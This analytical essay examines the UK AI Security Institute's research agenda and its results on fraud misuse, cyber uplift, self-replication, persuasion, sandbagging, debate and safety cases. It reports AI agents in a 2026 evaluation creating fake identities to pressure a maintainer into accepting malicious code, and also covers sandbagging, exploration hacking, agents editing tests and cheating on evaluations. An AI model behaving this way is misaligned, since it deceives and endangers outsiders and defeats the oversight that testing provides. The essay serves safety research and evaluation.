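The agenda's example of work is the test with the embezzlement question. Some of the test's questions were openly criminal, and others were "dual use", meaning an innocent person might also ask them. The test used only single text prompts and measured only whether the model complied.

Several of the eight future objectives would fix these weaknesses. The team planned to replace single questions with long tasks, to test models that produce sound, images and video, and to compare the help models give with what people can find by searching the internet. It also planned to search records of AI use for signs of crime, and to share its results with government so the police could set priorities.

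These objectives are fairly specific, so readers can check what became of them. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* reports that by July 2025 the team had built software that searches anonymised, publicly available records of AI use for signs of misuse. The team was also advertising for someone to lead the work.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues published the long tasks in February 2026, in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They tested 14 language models on three kinds of fraud: impersonation of a chief executive, identity theft, and romance scams, which cost British victims £106 million a year. They divided each fraud into six stages, such as gathering information about the victim and avoiding detection, and wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each stage, which made a conversation of twelve prompts.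 The user openly wanted to commit fraud in one version and asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security, in the other.

A language model graded the answers on two six-point scales. One was for actionability, or how ready the material was for use in a crime, and the other was for how far the information went beyond a web search. On both scales, 1 was a refusal and 2 was a generic answer. For actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and Mai and colleagues concluded from this that the models currently give criminals little practical help. But almost a third of responses scored 3 or more for information, and even a 3 meant that the model had organised the information more efficiently than a person could by hand.

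The study covered only part of what the agenda had described. For the comparison with internet search, Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what a search would turn up rather than having people attempt the tasks. They also tested only text, although the institute had named realistic audio and video as one of its main worries about crime.

The results also raise a question about how well this domain fits the institute's criteria. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the institute's blog post about the study, reported that larger and newer models were no more helpful to fraudsters, and neither were models with web search or extended reasoning. Helpfulness depended instead on safety training, which anyone can remove from an openly available model. If that is right, advanced capabilities do not make text-based fraud much worse, and the institute would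 do better to concentrate on voice and video.

The same post overstates how much of the danger comes from these "uncensored" models. It attributes the most harmful responses "almost entirely" to open models with weakened or missing guardrails. But Mai and colleagues found that uncensored models scored 4 or more on actionability in 22.5% of responses, against 5.6% across all models, so they cannot have supplied more than a quarter of the responses in the study. Their rate of high information scores was 10.7%, against 7.5% overall, so at most about 36% of those scores came from uncensored models. The rest came from models with their safety training in place, unless the post counts many more models as having weak guardrails.

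### A problem from 2016 for comparison

Amodei and colleagues wrote their entry on negative side effects, the one about the robot and the vase, to help readers start on a solution. It describes five approaches and difficulties with them. One approach is to penalise change directly. Another is to have robots learn from many tasks what to leave alone, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A third is to make the robot unsure what people want but fairly sure that a random change will be for the worse.

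The most mathematical approach is to keep a robot out of positions where it could easily do damage. A cleaning robot should not take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plans for the water. To penalise this, the designer needs a measure of the robot's influence. One candidate is *empowerment*:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the robot's future actions, S is the later state of the world, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits someone would learn about the later state by knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the robot could choose its actions.

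Amodei and colleagues then showed why this measure would not quite work. Suppose the robot can press a button that cuts off power to a million homes. It can only press or not press, so the button counts for just one bit of empowerment. But if somebody in the room writes down everything the robot does, the robot's empowerment is as high as possible, because these harmless notes depend on its every action. A penalty on empowerment could even lead a robot to smash a vase so that it no longer has the option of smashing it.

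The entry ends with an experiment. The researcher builds a toy world in which a software agent has to move a block past many vases. The researcher rearranges the vases each time and tests whether the agent learns to avoid them without explicit instructions. If it does, the researcher can move on to more realistic settings.

A student with a computer could start on this right away, but the criminal misuse work would be much harder to start. The agenda has no formula for uplift, its scale for grading models' answers doesn't include a comparison with a web search, and most students can't get the Home Office's help with a threat model. An outsider can still learn from the agenda that the institute wants evidence of how much more a criminal can do with AI than with a search engine, and which studies it already plans to run. The 2016 entry has no comparable information, so a reader who solved the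 problem of side effects would still have to find out who needed the solution.

### What the institute holds back

All ten lists of objectives begin by warning that the list is a sample and "will not be exhaustive", and that the institute may add to it after consulting experts or in response to government priorities. This protects the institute from criticism for omissions, and it means ministers can change what the teams work on without the institute publishing a new agenda.

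The largest gap in the agenda is dual-use science, for which it gives no problem statement, methods or objectives. Outsiders therefore cannot see which scenarios the dual-use science team considers plausible, how it tests for them or what it will do next. The team clearly exists, since other teams mention working with it or on its subject. The agenda's introduction also lists "chemical-biological risks" among the most serious risks the institute studies.

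The institute is more open about its results. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published in December, describes two private sets of questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, with more than 280 questions in each. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AI models passed the biology score in early 2024 and the chemistry score later that year. The institute also found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete the whole design. It withheld the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse.

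By October 2026, the AI Security Institute was also publishing some work on remedies. In one study, it examined whether developers could make open protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. It found this effective, but warned that further training might undo it. Researchers outside government can therefore find out a good deal about how capable the models are in biology, but it is much harder for them to find out whether a new test would duplicate one the institute already has.

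### What was new since March

Peter Kyle said in the statement that techUK reprinted that the agenda showed "for the first time" how the institute's work was safeguarding national security. The plan as a whole was new, but its three solution areas had already appeared on 11 March 2025 in the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a blog post that also advertised jobs and grants of up to £200,000. Some of the wording is identical, including a paragraph on attackers who hide instructions in data that an AI system will read.

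In March the institute had written that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the means to make them safe, and that after a year of building tests it would now work more on remedies. The May agenda describes a more even balance, or perhaps one that leans towards risks and measurement, because seven of the ten published entries are about risks and how to measure them. These seven entries were the main addition, along with the criteria for choosing risks, the routes to impact and the examples of work.

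The solution areas had changed too, some more than others. For safeguards, the March post began with the problem of protecting models that a company runs on its own computers. It described four kinds of defence:

- training the model to refuse harmful requests;
- monitoring the system while people use it;
- limiting the strongest or least restricted systems to vetted users;
- repairing weaknesses quickly.

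Only the first defence is much use once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then run a private copy. Even that defence becomes much weaker, since the user can retrain the copy. In May the institute was still concerned about open models, but it moved better testing of safeguards to the top of the list.

Control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they try to, kept most of its March priorities.

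The institute's plans for alignment changed the most between March and May. In March it wanted to break the subject into smaller problems and pay other people to solve them, but it had not said how it would find those problems. It mentioned debate as one of several methods it might support. By May it had decided to start with honesty, and to find the smaller problems by sketching safety cases and seeing where evidence was missing. The March post does not mention safety cases, although the institute had announced a programme of work on them in August 2024. Safety cases were already a tool for judging whether a system is safe, and the alignment team had begun to use them to decide what research to do.

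## Risk and measurement questions: what the agenda took up

The institute's risk teams mostly work on narrower versions of questions that the safety community had already asked. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether a model might have a dangerous ability that its makers had missed. The institute's cyber team asks whether an AI model could let a beginner carry out an attack that they could not carry out with a search engine.

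The agenda's sections on risk and measurement cite none of the earlier lists, so most of the similarities are overlaps in topic rather than borrowing. The clearest exception is the work on autonomous systems, where the institute uses the safety community's terminology.

| Question | On the earlier lists | In the agenda | Outcome | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous abilities** | Does a model have hazardous abilities that nobody has noticed? (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Which cyber-attacks could a model make possible, and for whom? | Reframed | Overlap |
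| **Crime** | Criminal uses of language models (Anwar and colleagues) | How much more does AI help criminals than the internet does? | Reframed | Overlap |
| **Self-replication** | No heading of its own | Can an AI system copy itself across the internet? | Adopted, but from evaluators | Trace: the term |
| **Underperforming in tests** | Might a model behave differently under observation? (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Three specific ways a model could mislead its testers | Adopted | Trace: the vocabulary |
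| **Persuasion** | Manipulation as one misuse of language models (Anwar and colleagues) | How far does AI change people's opinions, behaviour and wellbeing? | Reframed | Overlap |
| **Societal effects** | Jobs, inequality and education (Dafoe; Anwar and colleagues) | What are the early signs of large-scale harm in the UK? | Reframed | Overlap |
| **Reliability of tests** | There is no reliable way to measure what a model can do (Anwar and colleagues) | How can evaluations become accurate, robust and useful for decisions? | Adopted | Overlap |

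### Dangerous abilities and the people who might use them

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed searching a model for hidden abilities of any kind, whereas the AI Security Institute starts with specific attacks. Its cyber team works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, to describe attacks that would do serious damage. The team then works out which abilities a model would need for each attack, and how much expertise the attacker would have to supply. It is especially interested in bottlenecks. If models can already do four of the five steps in an attack, testing the fifth is more useful than running more tests of the other four.

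The targets are specific too, since the team planned to build simulations of company networks and of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. This specificity makes the results easier for a minister to use. But a set of scenarios can't include an attack that nobody on the team thought of, and the open-ended search that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted might find one. The institute partly makes up for this by having specialists probe each model without a fixed script.

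The AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models could complete half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023. Earlier in 2025, a model had for the first time completed an expert-level task, the kind that usually requires more than ten years' experience. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. Models were still poor at carrying out whole attacks. In a simulated network with nine stages, they increasingly completed the first but seldom the second or third.

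Some of these figures went out of date within months. Around the start of May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on its blog that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Later that month it reported that task length was doubling every few months and that the doubling had sped up. In July it found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in spring could be in freely available models by autumn.

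### How an uplift study works

The institute's main change to the community's questions about misuse was to compare AI with what people can already do. It planned "behavioural studies" of both hacking and crime, which work much like drug trials:

1. Researchers recruit people with similar, usually low, levels of skill and choose a task that resembles part of a real attack but is safe to attempt.
2. They assign people at random to two groups. One group can use an AI model and the other has only the internet.
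3. They grade everyone's work against the same standard, ideally without knowing which group it came from.
4. They compare the groups' success rates. The difference is the uplift.

Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might also be more skilled or determined, and the study would overestimate how much the model helped.

The Trends Report includes a virology result of this kind. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions), compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was probably large, but its exact size is uncertain.

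Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds 4.7 times as high do not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%. But if only 1% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have been less than 5%. The institute published the ratio without the success rates, so it is hard to tell how many more people could do the task with AI.

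A benchmark score can lead a government to overestimate or underestimate the risk from a model. A model may answer biology questions better than a biologist and still be useless to a beginner who can't follow its instructions. Or it may get a mediocre score but help beginners past the one step where they always get stuck. By late 2025, models scored up to 60% higher than people with doctorates on the institute's biology questions, but officials could not tell from this how many more people would succeed in a laboratory with a model's help.

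The institute had people carry out selected AI-written protocols in the laboratory to check that they were feasible. In internal studies, it also found that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This last finding is weaker evidence, because participants were not randomly assigned to use the model more, and the heavy users may have been keener.

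Uplift studies are slow, so a model may be a generation old by the time researchers have recruited volunteers, run the trial and graded the work. Benchmarks are therefore still useful for deciding which models are worth testing this way. The institute's blog index up to 26 October 2026 lists no results from the hacking study it had planned.

### Can an AI system copy itself?

Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running. The institute seems to have taken this question from people who tested models rather than from a list of open problems. The nonprofit now called METR tested GPT-4 for "autonomous replication" before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. In February 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, included the ability of AI systems to "create copies of themselves online" in its approach to evaluations.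 A UK government report from the same month used the words "autonomously replicate". By the time of the 2025 agenda, the institute was continuing its own project on self-replication.

The autonomous systems team adapts methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, which starts with a disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. To copy itself, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights, get computing power, install itself there and stay running. For its RepliBench benchmark, the team divided these steps into smaller abilities and tested each one, often with imitation websites and networks. The team wrote in the agenda that it expected to publish the details "shortly", although the paper had already come out in April.

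On 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The best scores on the four parts were uneven:

| Part of self-replication | Best score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Replicating onto the new computers | 46% |
| Staying there | 70% |

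If these were one model's chances of passing each stage, and the stages were independent, the model would pass all four about 22% of the time. The real figure is probably much lower, because the tests are simplified versions of real tasks and an actual AI system would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. RepliBench measures only ability, and as of December 2025 the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

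### Deliberate underperformance

Hendrycks and colleagues had worried that a model might behave differently under observation. Researchers have since named one version of this *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in a test. The institute's agenda used the term and described the worry more precisely. A model might recognise a test and hold back. It might wait for evidence that the date was too late for a pre-release test. Or it might do something harmful so rarely that a short test would miss it.

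The arithmetic of the third case is discouraging. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 attempts on average, a test of 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of catching the misbehaviour. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance, which is impractical if each attempt is a long task. But if a million people used the model once each, it would misbehave about 100 times. The institute therefore also planned research on finding rare behaviour with fewer attempts.

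Other terms in this part of the agenda are also good evidence of the AI safety community's influence, such as "exploration hacking", where a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that the training can't reinforce it. Few people outside AI safety would have used that phrase in early 2025, so the team had clearly read the community's work, but the vocabulary doesn't show which list, paper or colleague a question came from.

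In the Trends Report, the institute confirmed that models can sandbag when instructed to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found no case where a model wrote about intending to underperform. This is only mildly reassuring, because the search relied on models stating their intentions. In a few cases, a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

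The institute also compared sandbagging detectors that read a model's text with detectors that examine its internal activity. For small models, detectors based on internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while those that read the text got worse as tasks became harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. One likely reason is that models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and these can look just like deliberate ones.

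By 2026 the institute was also finding the opposite problem, models that scored too well. On 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Before trusting a score, testers now have to check for underperformance, which makes a model's developer look safer than it is, and for cheating, which can make the model look more capable than it is.

### Persuasion

In February 2024 the institute listed persuading and deceiving people among the abilities of autonomous AI systems, alongside self-copying. By May 2025 persuasion had moved to a separate team on human influence. The concern had widened from AI systems that manipulate their overseers to AI systems that change what millions of ordinary users think.

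The team studies open persuasion and two subtler risks. One is that people form one-sided emotional bonds with an AI system, which make them easier to manipulate. The other is that people are influenced for political or commercial ends without noticing. The team's work also remains connected to the older worry about loss of control. In the agenda's example, a detective chats with a person or an AI and tries to work out the gender of the other player, who may have been told to lie. The game closely resembles the one Alan Turing developed into his test of machine intelligence. The institute called the behaviour the game measures "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control".

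The team's largest published result so far is a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, which appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025. Almost 77,000 people took part in three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion on an issue before and after discussing it with a model, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group.

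Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade could add more than size did. The most effective single technique used a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, then sent that one. According to the Trends Report, this made two open-source models about two to three percentage points more persuasive. It could make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one, so restricting the biggest models would not keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

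Models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told them to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, they were more convincing, but more of their claims were false. A developer who trains a model only to change minds may therefore unintentionally make it less truthful.

Experiments in which people agree to discuss politics with an AI may overstate AI's influence outside the experiment. The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about how they used AI for political information and ran two randomised trials. As of 2025, it had found no sign that more persuasive models had led people to believe more misinformation, though this may not hold for newer models.

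### Effects on society

Dafoe's governance agenda and the list by Anwar and colleagues both dealt with jobs and the distribution of AI's benefits and harms. The institute took up parts of this as a monitoring problem. It planned to find out how people and businesses use AI, then model six large-scale risks:

- people relying too much on AI;
- markets or communications becoming unstable when many AI agents interact;
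- unreliable answers that damage health or security;
- economic instability from changes in the labour market;
- AI failures in critical national infrastructure;
- the mass spread of AI-generated content.

Dafoe had also asked what good governance would look like. The institute looks instead for evidence that something is going wrong, which suits an organisation of scientists who advise ministers but don't make policy. Its questions are also easier to answer. Researchers can use a survey to find out how many people ask a chatbot for comfort, but not to settle how a country should share the gains from automation.

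The institute has published some of this evidence. It reported in December 2025 that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. In spring 2026 it described a study of 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents, which it used to work out what the agents were doing. It had already seen people trusting agents with high-stakes jobs such as moving financial assets.

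The institute has done less on the economy. It wrote in the Trends Report that it focuses on effects closely tied to AI capabilities, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". This is narrower than the agenda's list, which had included the labour market seven months earlier. The institute ran a pilot study of workplace productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit, published in February 2026, but a productivity test can't show whether employers will cut jobs.

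### Whether the tests can be trusted

Anwar and colleagues wrote that researchers had no reliable way to measure what a language model could do, and Reuel and colleagues also listed the reliability of evaluations as an open problem. The institute's science of evaluations team took up the problem almost unchanged. It described a field with immature tools, haphazard data analysis and little agreement on methods, and it offered to scrutinise the institute's own tests as well as other people's. The overlap is weak evidence that these lists influenced the agenda, since anyone running a large testing programme would soon meet the same problems.

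One problem is that long tests produce little data. Suppose a new model succeeds on two of five attempts at a hard task. Its success rate is 40%, but five attempts are very few. If similar models succeeded on only 2 of 20 comparable attempts, an analyst could pool the results and estimate 4 out of 25, or 16%. The best estimate is probably somewhere between these figures, depending on how alike the models are. The institute's hierarchical Bayesian method estimates from the data how much weight to give the other models' results. The institute released a tool for this, HiBayES, within weeks of the agenda.

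Another problem is that a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. Under the agenda, a separate team works on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. In one experiment, staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a single model, without changing the model itself. Its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost ten percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as much text processing as an unoptimised version to reach a 25% success rate.

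In 2026 the institute found that limiting computing power during a test affects how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast AI appears to be progressing. The trend is still clear, but the institute's estimates of doubling time, including the eight-month figure, depend partly on how much computing power it allowed the models.

Other governments have similar difficulties. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from an international network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. AISI had promised in its agenda to turn research into shared standards, and this guidance is one of the clearer cases where it did so.

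### When a test reached real people

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Some of the AI agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations. Staff stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute made the incident public on 4 August.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the evaluation compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. Staff had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. This was normal practice for the institute's cyber tests.

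Agents took 19 actions outside the test, across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. But the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent working alone would act outside the test.

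In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive people. They were trying to solve a difficult challenge, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

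Amodei and colleagues described much the same difficulty in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot whose objective doesn't tell it to avoid knocking over a vase. The instructions given to the institute's agents lacked, among other things, a rule against pressuring strangers on the internet.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, presented the incident as part of a growing problem of control. The institute was more cautious because it could not tell when an agent knew that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. That uncertainty matters for judging whether an agent meant to deceive anyone, but it would not have helped the maintainer if the code had got through.

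There had been warnings before the actions in July. In April the institute reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the operators was. The report on cheating came out four days before the first of the actions. The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran, so its general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards.

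The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring that can block an agent, and a review of how it designs tests. It also planned an independent review by METR. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made the three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work.

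By then the institute had also begun testing for this kind of behaviour in simulations. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations protect bystanders, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in one, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues raised in 2021. The new limits on internet access involve a similar compromise. A real attacker would not face them, so the institute may now find it harder to measure the most a model could do for an attacker.

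## Alignment questions: from scalable oversight to fundable subproblems

Most of the institute's questions about risk are ones that anybody testing a dangerous product might ask. Its alignment questions have a more specific history, much of which starts with the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016). Four of the five appear in some form in the alignment section of the 2025 agenda, but only scalable oversight is still recognisably the same problem.

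### What became of the five problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed scalable oversight as one of five problems, and it is now the main subject of the alignment team's work at the AI Security Institute. The difficulty in 2016 was that a designer could not practically check a robot's work very often. The Institute is more worried about work too complex for people to judge efficiently. More frequent checks would help with the first problem but not the second, because the people checking can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

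The agenda's alignment section also has the clearest link to the 2016 list. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the institute cite the list when they define scalable oversight, and they write that their sketch formed the basis of the alignment section. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the six people who wrote the 2016 list, also wrote the 2018 paper on debate with Geoffrey Irving. Irving was the institute's chief scientist when the agenda came out, and left in 2026.

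The institute returns to distributional shift in a narrower form. Amodei and colleagues had asked about unfamiliar conditions in general, while the institute is concerned that a system that answered honestly in training may stop doing so once people are using it. It proposes *online training*, which means continuing to train the system while it is in use. It warns that this works only on average, so any single answer could still be dishonest.

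Reward hacking appears by name only once in the alignment section, in a passage about whether AI agents can safely do alignment research. The institute wants to study it in agents that write code. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a typical case, in which an agent edits the tests so that its program always passes. The agenda still covers the general problem under scalable oversight, because a better way of judging work leaves less for a system to exploit.

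The institute uses the word "exploration" for a problem that is almost the reverse of the 2016 one. The danger in 2016 was that a robot would do harm by trying too much, while the danger in 2025 is that a model will try too little, so a complete solution to the first problem would be almost no help with the second. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can only strengthen behaviour that the model actually tries. If a model never tries its best strategy, its training can settle down without teaching it to play well, and it might avoid the strategy on purpose (exploration hacking). The institute therefore wants a guarantee that a model has explored enough.

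The alignment section has no entry on side effects. The phrase reappeared in February 2026, when the institute's definition of alignment included AI that "avoids harmful side effects", but the institute did not pose this as a research question.

### Debate and the flaw that nobody could find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with an AI system that has written a large change to a company's software. A second AI system reviews the change and claims that one function gives the wrong value for a certain input. The first system goes through the function step by step to show the value is right. The reviewer objects to a single step, which relies on an outside code library. The first system quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can now look up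 the version and decide which system is right without reading the rest of the code.

A debate like this is *recursive*, meaning each move picks out one piece of the dispute and drops the rest. Buhl and colleagues compare it to the board game Go, where one game covers a tiny part of the possible lines of play but is still good evidence about which moves were best if both players are strong.

The early mathematical results were encouraging. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the rules include cross-examination to catch them contradicting themselves, a judge who can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of work can get the right answer to any question in the class NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions are so long that just checking one could take exponential time.

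Experiments with people soon showed why debaters' limits matter. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran debates about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled that Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules before reaching one she could not fix. A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something must be wrong, and the dishonest one could answer that if there were a flaw, the opponent would be able to point to it.

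Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It undermines the main hope behind debate, that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because a dishonest debater who doesn't know where the mistake in their argument is can't reveal it.

In 2023, Irving and two colleagues published one way around this problem, called doubly-efficient debate. It drops recursion and requires debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that a person could check. In the software example, the author system would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. An honest debater can win this game without unlimited computing power, but the method loses much of debate's appeal because debaters can no longer skip straight to the part in dispute.

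### Betting on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and changes who has to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and carry on until they reach something a person can judge.

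As a simplified example, suppose Alice's argument needs all of its 100 steps to be true, but one is false and neither player knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has to choose a step to attack, and he would find the false one about once in 100 tries. Under the newer rules, he can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps were independent, all 100 would hold only about 37% of the time, which isn't enough to support Alice's claim. To defend it, she has to show that one of his numbers is wrong in a particular direction, which she can't do reliably because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

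Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest Alice can always win this game if she has a suitable argument, and an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice. Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, whereas the older protocol could have required an impossible amount.

An argument can be correct and still be unsuitable for the protocol. Suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are true, but Bob is honestly only 99% sure of each. Alice still loses, because a little doubt about every step is enough to undermine her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Alice would do better with 100 tests of the software, any 80 of which would be convincing. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her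 claim, even when it is true. That is safe, but it could make the method useless for many questions. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

According to a July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposed another protocol and credited prover-estimator debate with avoiding obfuscation only where a problem breaks down into sufficiently stable parts.

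The institute wrote in May 2025 that it was optimistic about finding solutions to obfuscated arguments. A year later Irving was less optimistic, telling 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### Four claims about an AI researcher

Buhl and colleagues built their safety case sketch around prover-estimator debate before the paper on it came out. They imagined an AI company using a slightly superhuman system to do AI research, and considered the danger that the system would sabotage the work, for example by faking results. One copy of the system advises staff and can't run any code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might spend 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, then send back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre.

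The company trains the system through debate before using it and goes on doing so afterwards. To show that this is safe, it would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction will not grow too large while the system is in use.
4. A system with so few errors cannot do unacceptable damage in this setting.

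Exploration hacking is the main threat to the claim about training. A model might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues suggest half a dozen ways to detect this, some of which involve looking inside the model, but say they do not know how to get a robust guarantee.

The claim about correct answers is hard to support because debate is meant for questions that people can't check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that goes through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each line of dispute. M would take far too much computation to run. The company would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same results as M, and then argue that M is usually right.

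M could be wrong if human judges keep making the same mistakes, perhaps because a debater plays on their biases. It could also fail if a debater uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, and each judge sees only one of them. Older protocols with cross-examination prevent this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

The company would support the claim about errors during use by continuing to train the system on the same debate game. It would also train a checker to debate the finished paper several times and would use the paper only if it passed every time.

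Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. It is more useful for finding research problems. The argument divides each claim into smaller ones until it reaches either evidence or a gap, and it states what a researcher working on each gap may assume about the rest. For example, a learning theorist can study whether training has converged without having a view on human bias. The exercise also made the team more worried about some problems. One team member wrote in a LessWrong comment that it had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of alignment than before, which was encouraging because the problem might be tractable.

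*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* criticises this line of work for departing from practice in the industries it borrows from. Those industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have mostly used them to justify systems already built. This is a fair warning to any company that might fill in the four claims after training and treat the result as permission to proceed. The criticism applies less to the institute, which wrote its sketch before the system existed and used it to decide what to study.

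### A thousand errors in a million answers

The sketch relies on an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a system will have some property if its training has enough resources and converges. For debate, the property would be that the system answers correctly in all but a fraction ε of cases. Most earlier safety cases relied mainly on tests. The alignment team chose an approach between testing and full mathematical proof of a system's safety because it considered tests of today's models too weak to rely on for much more capable systems, and full proof too hard.

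The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the system gives a million answers, so about 1,000 are wrong. Suppose also that 100 of the million really matter, because they concern the code that protects the model's weights from theft.

If errors fall at random, the expected number among those 100 answers is 0.1. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. That would be worrying, but a single accidental mistake might well be harmless, and it is practically impossible for all 100 to be wrong.

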